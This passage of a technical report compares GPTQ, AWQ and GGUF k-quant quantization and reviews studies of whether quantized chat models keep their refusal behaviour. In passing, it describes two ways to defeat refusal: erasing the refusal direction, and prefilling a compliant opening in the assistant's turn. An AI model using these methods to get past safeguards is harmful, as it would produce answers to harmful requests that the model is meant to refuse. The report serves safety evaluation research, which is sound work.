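When some inputs are almost copies of each other, H is nearly singular and hard to invert, and small numerical errors can send the remaining weights far in the wrong direction. To prevent this, GPTQ uses damping, which adds a constant, 1% of the average diagonal entry, to every diagonal entry of H. In the example above, the second weight then moves by 0.0317 instead of 0.0320. Damping also helps because it is equivalent to adding a small penalty on any change in the weights, whatever the inputs. For large models, Frantar and colleagues also compute all the required rows of the inverse in advance with a Cholesky decomposition, a numerically stable way of factorizing a matrix.

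Lazy batches make GPTQ faster without changing the result, apart from ordinary floating-point differences. How GPTQ rounds a column depends only on earlier updates to that column, so it can postpone most updates to later columns. It handles 128 columns at a time, applies updates within that batch immediately, and updates the rest of the matrix when the batch is finished.

Frantar and colleagues tested GPTQ on OPT-175B, one of their two largest models. Perplexity was 8.34 at 16 bits, 10.54 after rounding to nearest at four bits, and 8.37 after GPTQ at four bits. Both four-bit versions used one scale for each row of weights. Using a separate scale for each smaller group of weights makes rounding to nearest much more accurate, as the LLaMA results show, so GPTQ improves on it less in the formats people use today.

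### Why AWQ looks at activations

AWQ starts from an experiment testing which weights matter. Lin and colleagues rounded OPT-6.7B to three bits, which raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. They then kept 1% of the input channels at 16 bits. A channel is one input to a layer and the weights that multiply it, which form one column of W. Keeping the channels with the largest weights lowered perplexity only to 22.37, and choosing channels at random also hardly helped. Keeping those with the largest average activations lowered it to 11.39.

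This is because an error in a weight is multiplied by the weight's input before it reaches the output. The same weight error causes sixteen times as much output error in a channel whose input averages 16 as in one whose input averages 1. Lin and colleagues also suspect that large inputs carry the more important features, but the explanation doesn't depend on that.

Storing a few channels at 16 bits makes the format awkward for hardware, so AWQ protects them in another way. It multiplies a channel's weights by a factor s greater than 1 before rounding and divides the channel's input by s afterwards. Without rounding, the two cancel. With rounding, the layer computes

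Q(w·s) · (x/s).

Rounding is off by a quarter of a step on average, whether or not the program has scaled the weight. If the old step is Δ and the new one is Δ′, the ratio of new error to old is therefore

(Δ′/Δ) · (1/s).

The step Δ depends on the largest weight in the group, and each group contains only one weight from any given channel. Scaling that weight by s usually leaves the maximum unchanged, so Δ′ ≈ Δ and the error shrinks by about a factor of s. The division adds little computation when the model runs, because the program can usually merge it into the preceding operation.

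### One channel with numbers

For example, a group whose largest weight is 0.70 might use a symmetric grid with a step of 0.10. One weight in the group is 0.14, and the input to its channel averages 16, while the other inputs average about 1. Plain rounding turns 0.14 into 0.10, and this error of −0.04 changes the output by −0.04 × 16 = −0.64 on average.

With s = 2, the weight becomes 0.28 and rounds to 0.30. The input becomes 8, and the product is 2.40, compared with 2.24 in the original. The output error is +0.16, a quarter of its previous size. The gain is not always this large. A weight of 0.12 would become 0.24, round to 0.20 and act like 0.10, as it did without scaling. Scaling by two guarantees only that the largest possible error on the weight falls from 0.05 to 0.025.

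A larger factor eventually harms the rest of the group. In another row, the same channel may have a weight of 0.30. With s = 2 this becomes 0.60, which is still below the group's maximum. With s = 4 it becomes 1.20, so the step grows to 0.171 and the other weights in that group have errors about 71% larger. Lin and colleagues measured this trade-off by scaling the 1% of channels with the largest activations in the three-bit OPT-6.7B build:

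| Factor s | Share with a changed step (%) | Average error on the scaled channels, relative to s = 1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 23.54 |
| 1.25 | 2.8 | 0.80 | 12.87 |
| 1.5 | 4.4 | 0.68 | 12.48 |
| 2 | 8.2 | 0.52 | 11.92 |
| 4 | 21.2 | 0.30 | 12.36 |

Going from 2 to 4 still helped the scaled channels, but the model as a whole got worse.

AWQ doesn't search for each channel's factor separately. It sets

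s_j = (average |x_j|)^α

for every channel j and tries 20 values of a single exponent α between 0 and 1 for the layer. For each value it rounds the layer, runs the calibration inputs through it, and measures the difference from the original output. It keeps the α with the smallest difference. At α = 0 there is no scaling. In the example, α = 0.25 gives the large channel a factor of 16^0.25 = 2, and α = 0.5 gives it a factor of 4, while channels with an average input of 1 keep a factor of 1. AWQ also clips the largest weights where this reduces the error. *Saliency-Aware Regularized Quantization Calibration for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a version of the formula that also divides by a power of the channel's average weight, so two AWQ builds with the same group size may not have used the same factors.

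### What each method protects

GPTQ preserves the weighted sums of inputs by letting errors on different weights cancel when their inputs usually occur together in the calibration text, even if this moves a weight well past the nearest grid value. AWQ protects individual channels by scaling their weights before rounding. It rounds each scaled weight to the nearest value and doesn't adjust any weight to make up for an error on another.

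GPTQ also uses far more information from the calibration text than AWQ does. It uses the correlation between every pair of inputs to a layer, which for 4,096 inputs means about 8.4 million separate numbers. AWQ uses 4,096 averages and one choice among 20 exponents, plus the clipping, so it has far fewer ways to fit peculiarities of the sample. Lin and colleagues present this as AWQ's main advantage. When they calibrated a three-bit model on emails and tested it on medical abstracts, or the reverse, the mismatch raised perplexity by 2.3 to 4.9 points with GPTQ and by only 0.5 to 0.6 with AWQ.

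GPTQ and AWQ can be combined, since GPTQ can round weights that AWQ has already scaled. On OPT-2.7B at two bits, combining them lowered perplexity from 28.15 with GPTQ alone to 25.70. At four bits, there is much less error to remove.

### Two hypotheses about refusal

Both methods minimize output error averaged over the calibration text. That text is usually a general sample, such as C4 in the GPTQ paper or the Pile (a large mixed collection that includes academic abstracts and emails) in the AWQ paper. These collections rarely contain a harmful request in a chat format followed by a refusal. If the calibration text never triggers a behaviour, the objective does not separately count errors in that behaviour.

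One hypothesis is that this harms refusal. Suppose that 0.01% of the calibration tokens resemble the moment at which a chat model decides to refuse. A rounding that makes the error on those tokens fifty times larger adds only about half a percent to the average, provided that they started with a typical amount of error. GPTQ would accept it in return for a slightly larger saving elsewhere. The two-weight example shows how this could happen. The table gives the output error of the same two roundings on single inputs:

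| Inputs | Round-to-nearest | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1, common in the calibration text | −0.07 | +0.03 |
| 0 and 1, less common | −0.03 | +0.07 |
| 1 and −1, rare | −0.01 | −0.11 |

GPTQ is better than plain rounding on the common pattern and much worse on the rare one. If harmful requests produced rare patterns in the layers that matter for refusal, GPTQ could disturb refusal more than plain rounding does, even while the quantized model predicted ordinary text better.

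*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) argues that objectives comparing a model's final outputs treat every token in the vocabulary equally, while the safety signal is concentrated in the relatively few tokens whose probabilities fine-tuning changed most. Its experiments also round activations to four bits, so they don't show how much this matters when only the weights are rounded. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) concludes that the choice of calibration data controls which behaviour GPTQ preserves, but the behaviour it studied was the model's uncertainty on multiple-choice questions. With AWQ, the benefit of selecting calibration data this way depended on the dataset.

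The opposite hypothesis is that lower output error protects every behaviour, including refusal. A harmful request is mostly ordinary language, and it passes through the same layers as any other text. If the inputs that are large on web text are also large on harmful requests, AWQ protects the right channels even when its sample text contains no such requests. If the correlations between inputs also carry over, GPTQ's error cancellation works on harmful requests too. Where they don't, the damping term still gives a little protection because it discourages large changes to the weights.

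Some evidence supports this for general quality. *RDQ* (2026) measured how far activations drift from the original model's under round-to-nearest, AWQ, GPTQ and three other quantization methods. The total drift correlated with the logarithm of perplexity at r = 0.999. But the comparison combined three-bit, four-bit and 16-bit models, a wide range that makes a high correlation easier to get. Perplexity also measures ordinary text prediction, which should improve under both hypotheses.

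The two hypotheses differ on how refusal should compare between builds that predict ordinary text equally well. If the calibration text underrepresents refusal, a GPTQ build should change refusal more than an equally good round-to-nearest build, and GPTQ should probably do worse than AWQ because it fits the calibration text more closely. If lower output error preserves all of the model's behavior, the two builds should do about equally well on refusal. Neither hypothesis predicts whether quantization will make a model refuse less or more.

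### The refusal direction after AWQ

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, compressed Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with several methods, including AWQ calibrated on the Pile. They then recomputed the refusal direction in each compressed model, using the method of Arditi and colleagues with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and compared it with the original model's direction.

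The comparison uses the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. After AWQ, the cosine was 0.996 for Llama-2 (about five degrees) and 0.994 for Llama-3 (about six degrees). The best direction also came from the same layer and token position as before quantization. Pruning, which compresses a model by setting some weights to zero, gave cosines between 0.337 and 0.902. Erasing the direction in the compressed Llama-2 models still made them comply with harmful requests, and adding it still made them refuse harmless ones.

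Chhabra and Khalili conclude that quantized models keep the original refusal mechanism and therefore its safety. The claim about the mechanism is reasonable for the two models they tested, but the claim about safety goes beyond their data, because they report attack success rates only for the original and pruned models. Their pruning results also show that the cosine is a poor guide to behaviour. Two pruned versions of Llama-2 had similar cosines, 0.337 and 0.351, but on plain harmful requests the attack succeeded 60% of the time against one and 17% against the other, compared with 16% against the original.

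The bit width is also uncertain. The paper gives a compression rate of 50% for every method, which would mean eight bits per weight for a 16-bit model. AWQ builds normally have four, and the figure may apply only to pruning. If it does apply to AWQ, the test provides little evidence about four-bit models.

Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, raises a statistical objection. The refusal direction is an estimate from a limited number of prompts, so even two estimates from the same model differ somewhat. If d is the number of dimensions, n the number of prompts of each kind, and ρ the distance between the harmful and harmless averages relative to the spread within each class, then estimates from two halves of the prompts should have a cosine of about

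1/(1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d.

A cosine between the original and quantized models' directions means little unless we know what cosine estimation noise alone would produce. Varshney treats the number of prompts of each kind, n, as unreported and finds that the AWQ cosine of 0.996 could be at or below the noise level if n were 512 or more. However, Chhabra and Khalili describe using 128 prompts of each kind. With n = 128, Varshney's formula gives a noise level of 0.967 or 0.987, depending on how we apply his measurement of ρ from a smaller model to Llama-2-7B. The AWQ cosine is above both, so there is no sign of a rotation larger than the estimation noise, although a smaller one could have gone unnoticed.

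Varshney did detect a rotation when he simulated plain rounding in groups on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The cosine was 0.9999 at eight bits but 0.965 at four, an angle of about 15 degrees. Two halves of the prompts within the same four-bit model agreed at 0.980 on average, with a spread of 0.005, so noise alone doesn't explain the gap. The two studies also differ in the model, its size and possibly the bit width, so they don't establish that AWQ preserves the direction better than plain rounding does.

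Rounding could preserve the direction perfectly and still move activations along it. If it shifted every harmful prompt the same distance towards the harmless side, the model could stop refusing borderline prompts. Kaya measured positions along the direction and found that four-bit rounding moves them even in settings where the model's behaviour doesn't change. The AWQ measurement is still evidence against severe damage to the refusal mechanism, of the kind that pruning sometimes causes.

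### Software and capability tests

AutoGPTQ and AutoAWQ, the programs that made most of the older GPTQ and AWQ builds, are no longer current. According to Hugging Face's GPTQ documentation, Transformers no longer supports AutoGPTQ, and users should install GPT-QModel instead. vLLM's *AutoAWQ* page marks the AutoAWQ library as deprecated and directs users to llm-compressor, a vLLM project tool whose AWQ code derives from AutoAWQ. GPT-QModel's release notes on PyPI list work on AWQ as well as GPTQ, so the program's name no longer identifies the quantization method.

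The broadest capability comparison comes from Lee, Park and colleagues, in *Exploring the Trade-Offs*, a paper at the 2025 IJCAI conference. They tested 12 instruction-tuned models of 1 to 405 billion parameters on 13 datasets and concluded that AWQ tends to beat GPTQ. The table gives average scores on six of the tests, including school mathematics and general knowledge, for the models that they quantized with AutoGPTQ:

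| Model | Original | GPTQ | AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 53.1 | 49.3 | 51.8 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 58.3 | 56.8 | 57.8 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 66.5 | 65.0 | 65.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 69.2 | 68.0 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 78.8 | 78.5 | 78.7 |

AWQ was ahead on four of the five, but by a wide margin only on the smallest Llama-2. On Llama-3.1-8B, GPTQ was ahead by about half a point. A second GPTQ build of the same model, made with llm-compressor, scored 66.9, so the choice of program mattered more there than the choice between GPTQ and AWQ. The largest gap in the paper, 42.1 for AWQ against 37.7 for GPTQ on Llama-3.2-1B, is less relevant because Lee and colleagues made that "GPTQ" build with AutoRound, which tunes the rounding by gradient steps and doesn't use the GPTQ update.

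More recently, *Coverage-Based Calibration for Post-Training Quantization via Weighted Set Cover over Outlier Channels* (2026) similarly reports slightly lower four-bit accuracy with GPTQ than with AWQ for every calibration set tested.

A method can lead on average and still do much worse on one kind of behaviour. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about its answer, Llama-3.1-405B scored 76.2 at 16 bits, 72.9 with GPTQ and 47.5 with AWQ. Yet the same AWQ build averaged slightly higher than the original on the six tests in the table. Lee and colleagues don't explain the drop on IFEval, and it may be a fault in one build. None of the 13 datasets measures refusal.

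## GGUF k-quants: nested blocks and mixed precision

The GGUF format stores a language model's weights, vocabulary and chat template in a single file. llama.cpp, the open-source program that introduced it, runs these files on ordinary laptops and graphics cards. The *GGUF quantization guide* explains that most file names give the number of bits, then the method, then the size, so Q4_K_M means four bits, k-quant, medium. "Medium" refers to the recipe for quantizing the whole file, not to the size of the model.

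Unlike GPTQ and AWQ, k-quants need no calibration data, though llama.cpp can use it.

### The Q4_K layout

In an integer format with groups of 32, the scales and offsets add one bit per weight. Iwan Kawrakow (2023), in *QX_4 quantization*, proposed a more compact arrangement, in which each small block has a short, quantized scale and all the blocks in a larger super-block share one 16-bit scale. He considered it particularly useful at two and three bits, but it also beat two of llama.cpp's existing four-bit formats. The k-quants grew out of this idea.

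Q4_K, the four-bit type, has three levels:

1. A super-block contains 256 weights from one row of a matrix, divided into eight sub-blocks of 32. Each weight has a four-bit code q, from 0 to 15.
2. Each sub-block has a six-bit scale a and a six-bit minimum b, both whole numbers from 0 to 63.
3. The super-block has two 16-bit factors, d and d_min, which convert those whole numbers into real values.

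To recover a weight, llama.cpp computes

ŵ = (d·a)·q − d_min·b.

The product d·a is the step between neighbouring values, and −d_min·b is the lowest value in the sub-block. Neither d_min nor b is negative, so the grid always starts at or below zero.

For example, take a super-block with d = 0.001 and d_min = 0.005. Two of its sub-blocks might decode like this:

| Scale a | Minimum b | Step | Code 0 | Code 8 | Code 15 |
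|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 0.050 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 24 | 0.020 | −0.12 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

The same code stands for 0.10 in one sub-block and 0.04 in the other. Each sub-block has its own range, as in an integer format with groups of 32, but the total is 4.50 bits per weight instead of 5.00.

Rounding the scales saves space but slightly reduces accuracy. If the ideal step for the second sub-block is 0.0204, the nearest available step is 0.020, which lowers the sub-block's top value by 15 × 0.0004 = 0.006. After rounding the scales, llama.cpp chooses the four-bit codes again to fit the rounded steps.

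An outlier mainly harms the 32 weights in its own sub-block. It can also raise d for the whole super-block, because llama.cpp normally sets d so that the largest of the eight scales gets the code 63. If a neighbouring sub-block's scale then works out to a code of 2.5, llama.cpp has to round it to 2 or 3, which makes that sub-block's step size wrong by a fifth.

### Searching for the scale and minimum

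Plain affine rounding fits its grid to the two extreme weights in a group, but a slightly different grid may suit the other 30 better. llama.cpp therefore searches for one. The commit list of Kawrakow's *Quantization improvements for k_quants* (2023) calls the search routine make_qkx2_quants. It looks for the step s and lowest value m that minimize

Σ ωᵢ (s·qᵢ + m − wᵢ)²,

where ωᵢ says how much an error on weight i counts.

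The codes and the grid depend on each other, so the exact minimum is hard to find. The routine tries 21 candidate step sizes, from one fourteenth to one sixteenth of the range. For each one, it rounds the weights to codes, holds those codes fixed, and fits s and m to them by weighted least squares. It keeps the best fit, or the original grid if that was better.

Without calibration data, llama.cpp sets ωᵢ to the sub-block's root mean square plus |wᵢ|, so errors on large weights count somewhat more. This assumes that large weights matter more, which is only a guess.

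### The importance matrix

With an importance matrix, llama.cpp can use measured activations instead. It runs calibration text through the original model and records the average squared activation zᵢ at each input of each matrix. The error weights for Q4_K then become

ωᵢ = zᵢ·√(σ² + wᵢ²),

where σ² is twice the mean squared weight in the super-block. An error counts ten times as much if the mean square of its input is ten times as large.

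The table illustrates the search on the eight weights used earlier to compare round-to-nearest with NF4 (0.04, −0.12, 0.07, −0.03, 0.16, −0.21, 0.09 and 0.70). It leaves out the rounding of the scales and the effect of weight size on ωᵢ. The last column counts the error on −0.12 ten times, as if that weight's input had ten times the mean square of the other inputs.

| Grid | Step | Lowest value | Error on −0.12 | Squared error, equal counts | Squared error, −0.12 counted ten times |
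|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the extremes | 0.0607 | −0.210 | −0.029 | 0.00151 | 0.00925 |
| Search, equal counts | 0.0614 | −0.219 | +0.023 | 0.00129 | 0.00623 |
| Search, −0.12 counted ten times | 0.0585 | −0.184 | −0.006 | 0.00209 | 0.00237 |

The search lowers the squared error by 14% when it counts every weight equally. If it instead counts −0.12 ten times, that weight becomes much more accurate, but the others get worse. For instance, the weight of −0.21 now decodes to −0.184. The errors then add up to more than they did on the simple grid when all weights are counted equally.

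Q4_K gives every weight four bits and varies only the position and spacing of the sixteen values those bits can represent. Stratosphere Linux IPS's *Quantization and Deployment for Finetuned Models* describes this as keeping important weights at higher precision, which is misleading for Q4_K.

An importance matrix contains much less information than GPTQ's matrix H, because its entries correspond only to the diagonal of H and leave out the correlations between inputs. llama.cpp also rounds each weight to the nearest value on its grid, without shifting other weights to cancel the error. In this respect k-quants are closer to AWQ, though they adjust the grid instead of scaling the channels.

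Calibration text without refusals could skew this search too, but the search can adjust only two numbers for every 32 weights, which limits how closely it can fit the sample. A k-quant made without an importance matrix can't have this problem.

### The S, M and L recipes

Q4_K is a format for storing a matrix, while Q4_K_S and Q4_K_M are recipes for a whole model. According to notes on a set of GGUF files by datatab, a Hugging Face user, the medium recipe, Q4_K_M, stores half of the attention.wv and feed_forward.w2 matrices as Q6_K and the others as Q4_K. The wv matrix computes the content that attention passes from one token to another. The w2 matrix, the last in each feed-forward block, writes the block's result back into the activations.

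In llama.cpp's code, the half consists of the first eighth of the layers, the last eighth, and every third layer in between. In a model with 32 layers, that is exactly 16.

Q6_K, a six-bit type, has sixteen sub-blocks of 16 weights with 8-bit scales, for a total of 6.5625 bits per weight, according to *Explanation of the new k-quant methods*. It is very close to lossless by perplexity, the usual measure. On Llama 2 7B, Kawrakow (2023) measured a perplexity of 5.7963 at 16 bits and 5.8067 with Q6_K.

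The recipe explains why the average is well above four and a half bits. In Llama 2 7B, the wv and w2 matrices at six bits hold 14.7% of the weights. The output matrix, which turns the final activations into token probabilities, holds another 1.9%. A commenter in *Quantization of output weight* notes that Kawrakow's recipes store it at six bits in builds of three bits and up. The average is therefore

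0.166 × 6.5625 + 0.834 × 4.5 = 4.84,

which matches the figure that llama.cpp lists for this model.

Llama-3.2-3B also uses its word embedding table as the output matrix, so the table gets six bits too. About a quarter of the model's weights are then stored at six bits, which raises the average to 5.00 bits per weight.

Q4_K_S, the small recipe, gives extra bits to fewer matrices and averages 4.58 bits per weight on Llama 2 7B. llama.cpp has no large four-bit recipe, but its three-bit recipes come in S, M and L, which average 3.50, 3.91 and 4.27 bits. Q3_K_L uses slightly more bits per weight than a "4-bit" GPTQ build with groups of 128, although the k-quant figure covers the whole file and the GPTQ figure covers only the rounded matrices.

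Some small models have matrices that don't fit the k-quant formats. Most matrices in Qwen2.5-0.5B have rows of 896 weights, which don't divide evenly into super-blocks of 256. llama.cpp stores these matrices in older formats with blocks of 32, so a Q4_K_M file of that model contains relatively little Q4_K.

### Files with the same name can differ

You usually can't tell from a GGUF file's name whether its maker used an importance matrix, or what text the matrix was computed from. Kaya made his Q4_K_M builds without one, so his results may not apply to files made with one.

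The program also changes over time. Kawrakow's 2023 pull request changed the scale search and the choice of matrices, and ikawrakow (2024), the same developer under his GitHub name, merged another change to how Q4_K rounds. Two people who quantize the same model to Q4_K_M with copies of llama.cpp a year apart can therefore get different rounding errors.

Publishers may also use their own recipes. In version 2.0 of Unsloth's "dynamic" builds, the choice of which layers get more bits varied by model, and Unsloth announced that all its later GGUF uploads would use its own calibration data. Version 3.0, introduced with Qwen3.8-27B, has a new way of choosing those layers and a new calibration set refined for coding agents, chat and multilingual text. An Unsloth file and one made with llama.cpp's defaults may differ in calibration text and in which layers get extra bits, even if both have "Q4_K"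 in their names.

Such differences might affect behaviour. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tests whether small models can still define rare words after GGUF quantization. Q4_K_M preserved this ability in every build of one billion parameters or more except Unsloth's build of Llama-3.2-1B, which lost 5%. Calibration or layer choice may be the cause, but one exception isn't enough to tell. The paper recommends testing the particular file you intend to use, which seems equally sensible for refusal.

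### Three reasons a k-quant might keep refusal better

If a Q4_K_M build refuses as often as the original but a GPTQ build of the same model refuses less, the quantization algorithm is only one possible reason for the difference.

One explanation is that Q4_K_M uses more bits, which makes its rounding errors smaller. A Q4_K_M file averages nearly five bits per weight, although Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 134 v3* describes the GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ builds it compares as having comparable widths of about four.

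A second explanation is that the extra bits go where they help most. According to the commit message for Kawrakow's 2023 pull request, storing the wv and w2 matrices of the first two layers at six bits enlarged the Q4_K_S build of LLaMA-2 by 0.8% and lowered its perplexity from 6.0041 to 5.9138. The 16-bit model's perplexity is 5.7963, so the change removed more than two fifths of the increase caused by quantization.

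*LookAtMyQuant* (2026) takes placement further by compressing one part of a model at a time, measuring the damage, and choosing a quantization type for each part within a fixed file size. It measures damage by KL divergence, which is zero when the compressed model assigns the same next-token probabilities as the original and grows as they diverge. On Gemma 4 E2B, the tool's file using only llama.cpp's own types had a divergence of 0.012, compared with 0.160 for a Q4_K_M file of the same size. The comparison favours the tool because it chooses types to minimize this measure, but the gap is still large and suggests that Q4_K_M's fixed recipe was a poor fit for that model.

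Kawrakow judged the placement of the extra bits in Q4_K_M by perplexity, so any benefit for refusal would be a side effect. The placement could help because w2 writes directly into the activations that carry the refusal direction, and smaller errors in w2 should disturb them less. The benefit may be limited, though, because half of the w2 matrices stay at four bits, as do all the attention output matrices, which write into the same activations.

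The third possibility is that rounding error differs at the same number of bits. A later type by ikawrakow uses 4.5 bits per weight, like Q4_K, but has blocks of 16 and unevenly spaced values that can shift from block to block. Using it in place of Q4_K cut the increase in perplexity on LLaMA-3.1-8B from 2.9% to 1.77%, so formats that take the same storage can have different errors. Refusal may differ even when the total error is the same, since two errors of the same size can push borderline replies in opposite directions. In that case, Q4_K_M may have done well on one model by chance and could do worse on the next.

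### A comparison that would separate them

llama.cpp can store every matrix in a single type, and it also lets users choose a type for each matrix. A researcher could use these options to change one thing at a time, starting from the same original:

| Builds to compare | What differs | Explanation tested |
|---|---|---|
| Q4_K throughout; a mix as large as Q4_K_M with the six-bit matrices chosen at random | Average bits | More bits |
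| The random mix; Q4_K_M | Which matrices have six bits | Better placement |
| Q4_K throughout; a GPTQ build with groups of 64, a scale and an offset, at 4.50 bits | Group structure and choice of values | Different rounding error |

If the random mix keeps refusal as well as Q4_K_M does, where the extra bits go probably doesn't matter much. If a build that uses Q4_K throughout already keeps refusal and the GPTQ build doesn't, the extra bits in Q4_K_M aren't needed to explain the difference.

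The first two comparisons should average over several random mixes, because each choice of matrices gives the model a different rounding error, with its own accidental effect on refusal. The researcher should also repeat the third comparison on several models, because a difference on one model could be an accident of that model's weights. None of the k-quant builds should use an importance matrix, unless the researcher also wants to study calibration.

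The runtime is a problem in the third row because GPTQ builds normally run in a program other than llama.cpp. One workaround is llama.cpp's older Q4_1 format, which stores a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset for every 32 weights. It can hold the values of a GPTQ build with groups of 64 almost exactly, by storing each scale and offset twice. The file would take up 5 bits per weight instead of 4.50, but the rounding error would be the same, and both builds could run in llama.cpp with the same prompt format.

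The published comparisons cover only parts of this design. Kadadekar compared seven levels of GGUF builds with AWQ and GPTQ builds, which doesn't separate the three explanations. Kaya matched Q4_K_M with an integer build at 5.00 bits, and in one model only the integer build shifted, so the number of bits can't explain that difference.

### Compliant openings in GGUF builds

In *Quantization Breaks the Format* (EMNLP 2026, industry track), Park, Kim and Lee studied safety in GGUF builds specifically. They wrote the opening of a compliant answer into the assistant's turn of the chat and let the build continue from there. Kaya reports that failures at two bits were concentrated in the smallest models.

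The finding fits a simple explanation, which is that severe rounding damages most behaviours and small models have the least spare capacity. *Saying, Not Knowing* describes a similar pattern for word knowledge. It advises assuming that models of up to about two billion parameters have lost definitions below four bits, even if they still write fluently. Among models below one billion parameters, two of the three builds it tested had lost a material amount of accuracy at four bits.

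The failures at two bits provide little evidence about k-quants at four bits. Qi and colleagues showed that a compliant opening can also defeat refusal at 16 bits, so a failure counts against quantization only if the unquantized model resisted the same opening. Park, Kim and Lee tested GGUF builds, so the size pattern can't show whether GPTQ or AWQ would have done better or worse at the same bit width.

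## Audits in which no method is consistently safest

Several research groups have quantized the same model with two or more methods and tested each build on harmful requests. None of the audits in this section includes NF4 or a k-quant, so of the four methods compared in this report, they mostly test AWQ against GPTQ. The differences are small, and which method is safer often changes with the model or the set of prompts. Kaya notes similar inconsistency across six audits, although one of the six, by Kadadekar, reports much larger differences.

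Most of these audits report the share of replies that a judge calls safe, or the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful reply, rather than counting refusals directly. These measures don't have to change with the refusal rate, because a model that stops refusing harmful requests may reply with harmless advice or nonsense instead.

### AWQ and QUIK change places

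Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 at four bits with AWQ and two methods outside this report's four, QUIK and QuIP#. QUIK rounds on an evenly spaced grid, as AWQ does, but leaves some especially important parts of each matrix unrounded. QuIP# first transforms the weights to smooth out the outliers, then rounds several weights at a time to an entry in a fixed list. These two methods are included here only to show whether a ranking found on one model holds on another. The numbers below come from the paper's early version, which covers 24 settings, while a later version covers 66 variants.

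The prompts were the English questions of XSafety, a general safety set, and OpenSafetyMini, a harder selection from it. To make the selection, Kharinaev and colleagues asked GPT-4o ten times per question how likely a model was to decline on ethical grounds. They dropped every question that averaged below 50%, removed the poorly worded ones by hand, and kept 1,067. The judge was Gemma 2 27B, which agreed with human labels 92% of the time. The table gives the percentage of safe replies:

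| Build | Llama, XSafety | Llama, OpenSafetyMini | Mistral, XSafety | Mistral, OpenSafetyMini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.8 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.8 |
| AWQ | 93.2 | 89.5 | 89.9 | 83.1 |
| QUIK | 93.2 | 93.3 | 83.2 | 76.4 |
| QuIP# | 89.3 | 84.4 | 89.8 | 79.5 |

On OpenSafetyMini, AWQ lowered Llama's score by 3.6 points, while QUIK did not lower it. On Mistral, AWQ lowered the score by 1.7 points and QUIK by 8.4. QuIP# scored lowest of the three on Llama but higher than QUIK on Mistral. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but if we treat each build's replies as an independent sample, QUIK's lead over AWQ on Llama is 3.8 points with a rough 95% margin of 2.4, and AWQ's lead on Mistral is 6.8 points with a margin of 3.4. Chance in the choice of questions probably doesn't explain the reversal.

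The Llama result is the weaker of the two. On XSafety, the AWQ and QUIK builds of Llama were one reply apart out of 2,800. The judge disagreed with people on 8% of replies, more than twice AWQ's loss, so the loss could be an artefact if those errors were unevenly split between the two builds. Five linguists labelled the QUIK build's replies and found 90.8% safe, compared with 90.6% for the original, but they didn't label the AWQ build's replies.

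Kharinaev and colleagues suggest that the parts QUIK leaves unrounded preserved some of Llama's safety. That is plausible, but the same feature didn't help Mistral. They describe Mistral as unaligned, so it may have had less safety training for QUIK to preserve.

They also ran SafetyBench, a set of about 11,400 multiple-choice questions about safety. It was nearly useless for studying refusal because it tests whether a model can recognise the safe option, which a model can do without refusing anything. Removing the refusal direction from Llama lowered its rate of safe replies on OpenSafetyMini from 93.1% to 63.3% but left its SafetyBench score unchanged at 73.9%.

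### AWQ and GPTQ with repeated runs

The most useful direct comparison comes from Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*. They made four-bit AWQ and GPTQ builds of three chat models. On two of the tests below, they ran each build with three random seeds, which shows how much the results vary when the weights stay the same.

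They followed the settings of the original AWQ and GPTQ papers, including the calibration data. If those settings include one scale per row for GPTQ and groups of 128 for AWQ, the GPTQ builds had slightly fewer bits per weight and larger rounding errors, which would put GPTQ at a disadvantage.

Three of their tests use harmful requests in English:

- MultiJail has 315 direct requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite labels each reply safe, unsafe or invalid, where invalid means nonsensical or unrelated to the request.
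- Do-Not-Answer has 939 requests that a model should decline. A Longformer classifier, a small model trained for this task, labels the replies.
- HEx-PHI has 300 requests. The model answers each one under 49 different decoding settings, a scoring model picks the worst of the 49 replies, and a classifier decides whether that reply is harmful. This measures something close to the worst case.

The table gives the mean and, where the paper reports it, the standard deviation over the three seeds:

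| Model | Build | MultiJail, safe (%) | Do-Not-Answer, harmful (%) | HEx-PHI, harmful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | Original | 92.9 ± 1.5 | 5.4 ± 0.5 | 9.3 |
| Gemma-7B | AWQ | 93.7 ± 1.6 | 8.0 ± 1.0 | 8.7 |
| Gemma-7B | GPTQ | 93.4 ± 0.4 | 8.3 ± 1.0 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 83.3 ± 3.3 | 6.1 ± 0.3 | 9.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AWQ | 80.6 ± 3.0 | 6.0 ± 0.5 | 9.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPTQ | 78.7 ± 3.5 | 6.7 ± 0.3 | 11.0 |
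| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 87.1 ± 3.0 | 3.2 ± 0.3 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AWQ | 87.7 ± 0.3 | 3.6 ± 0.2 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPTQ | 87.0 ± 0.6 | 3.4 ± 0.4 | 15.0 |

On MultiJail, the original Llama scored 83.3%, the AWQ build 80.6% and the GPTQ build 78.7%. Runs of the same Llama build differed by about three points, so the two-point gap between AWQ and GPTQ is within run-to-run variation. Quantization barely changed the scores for Gemma and Qwen.

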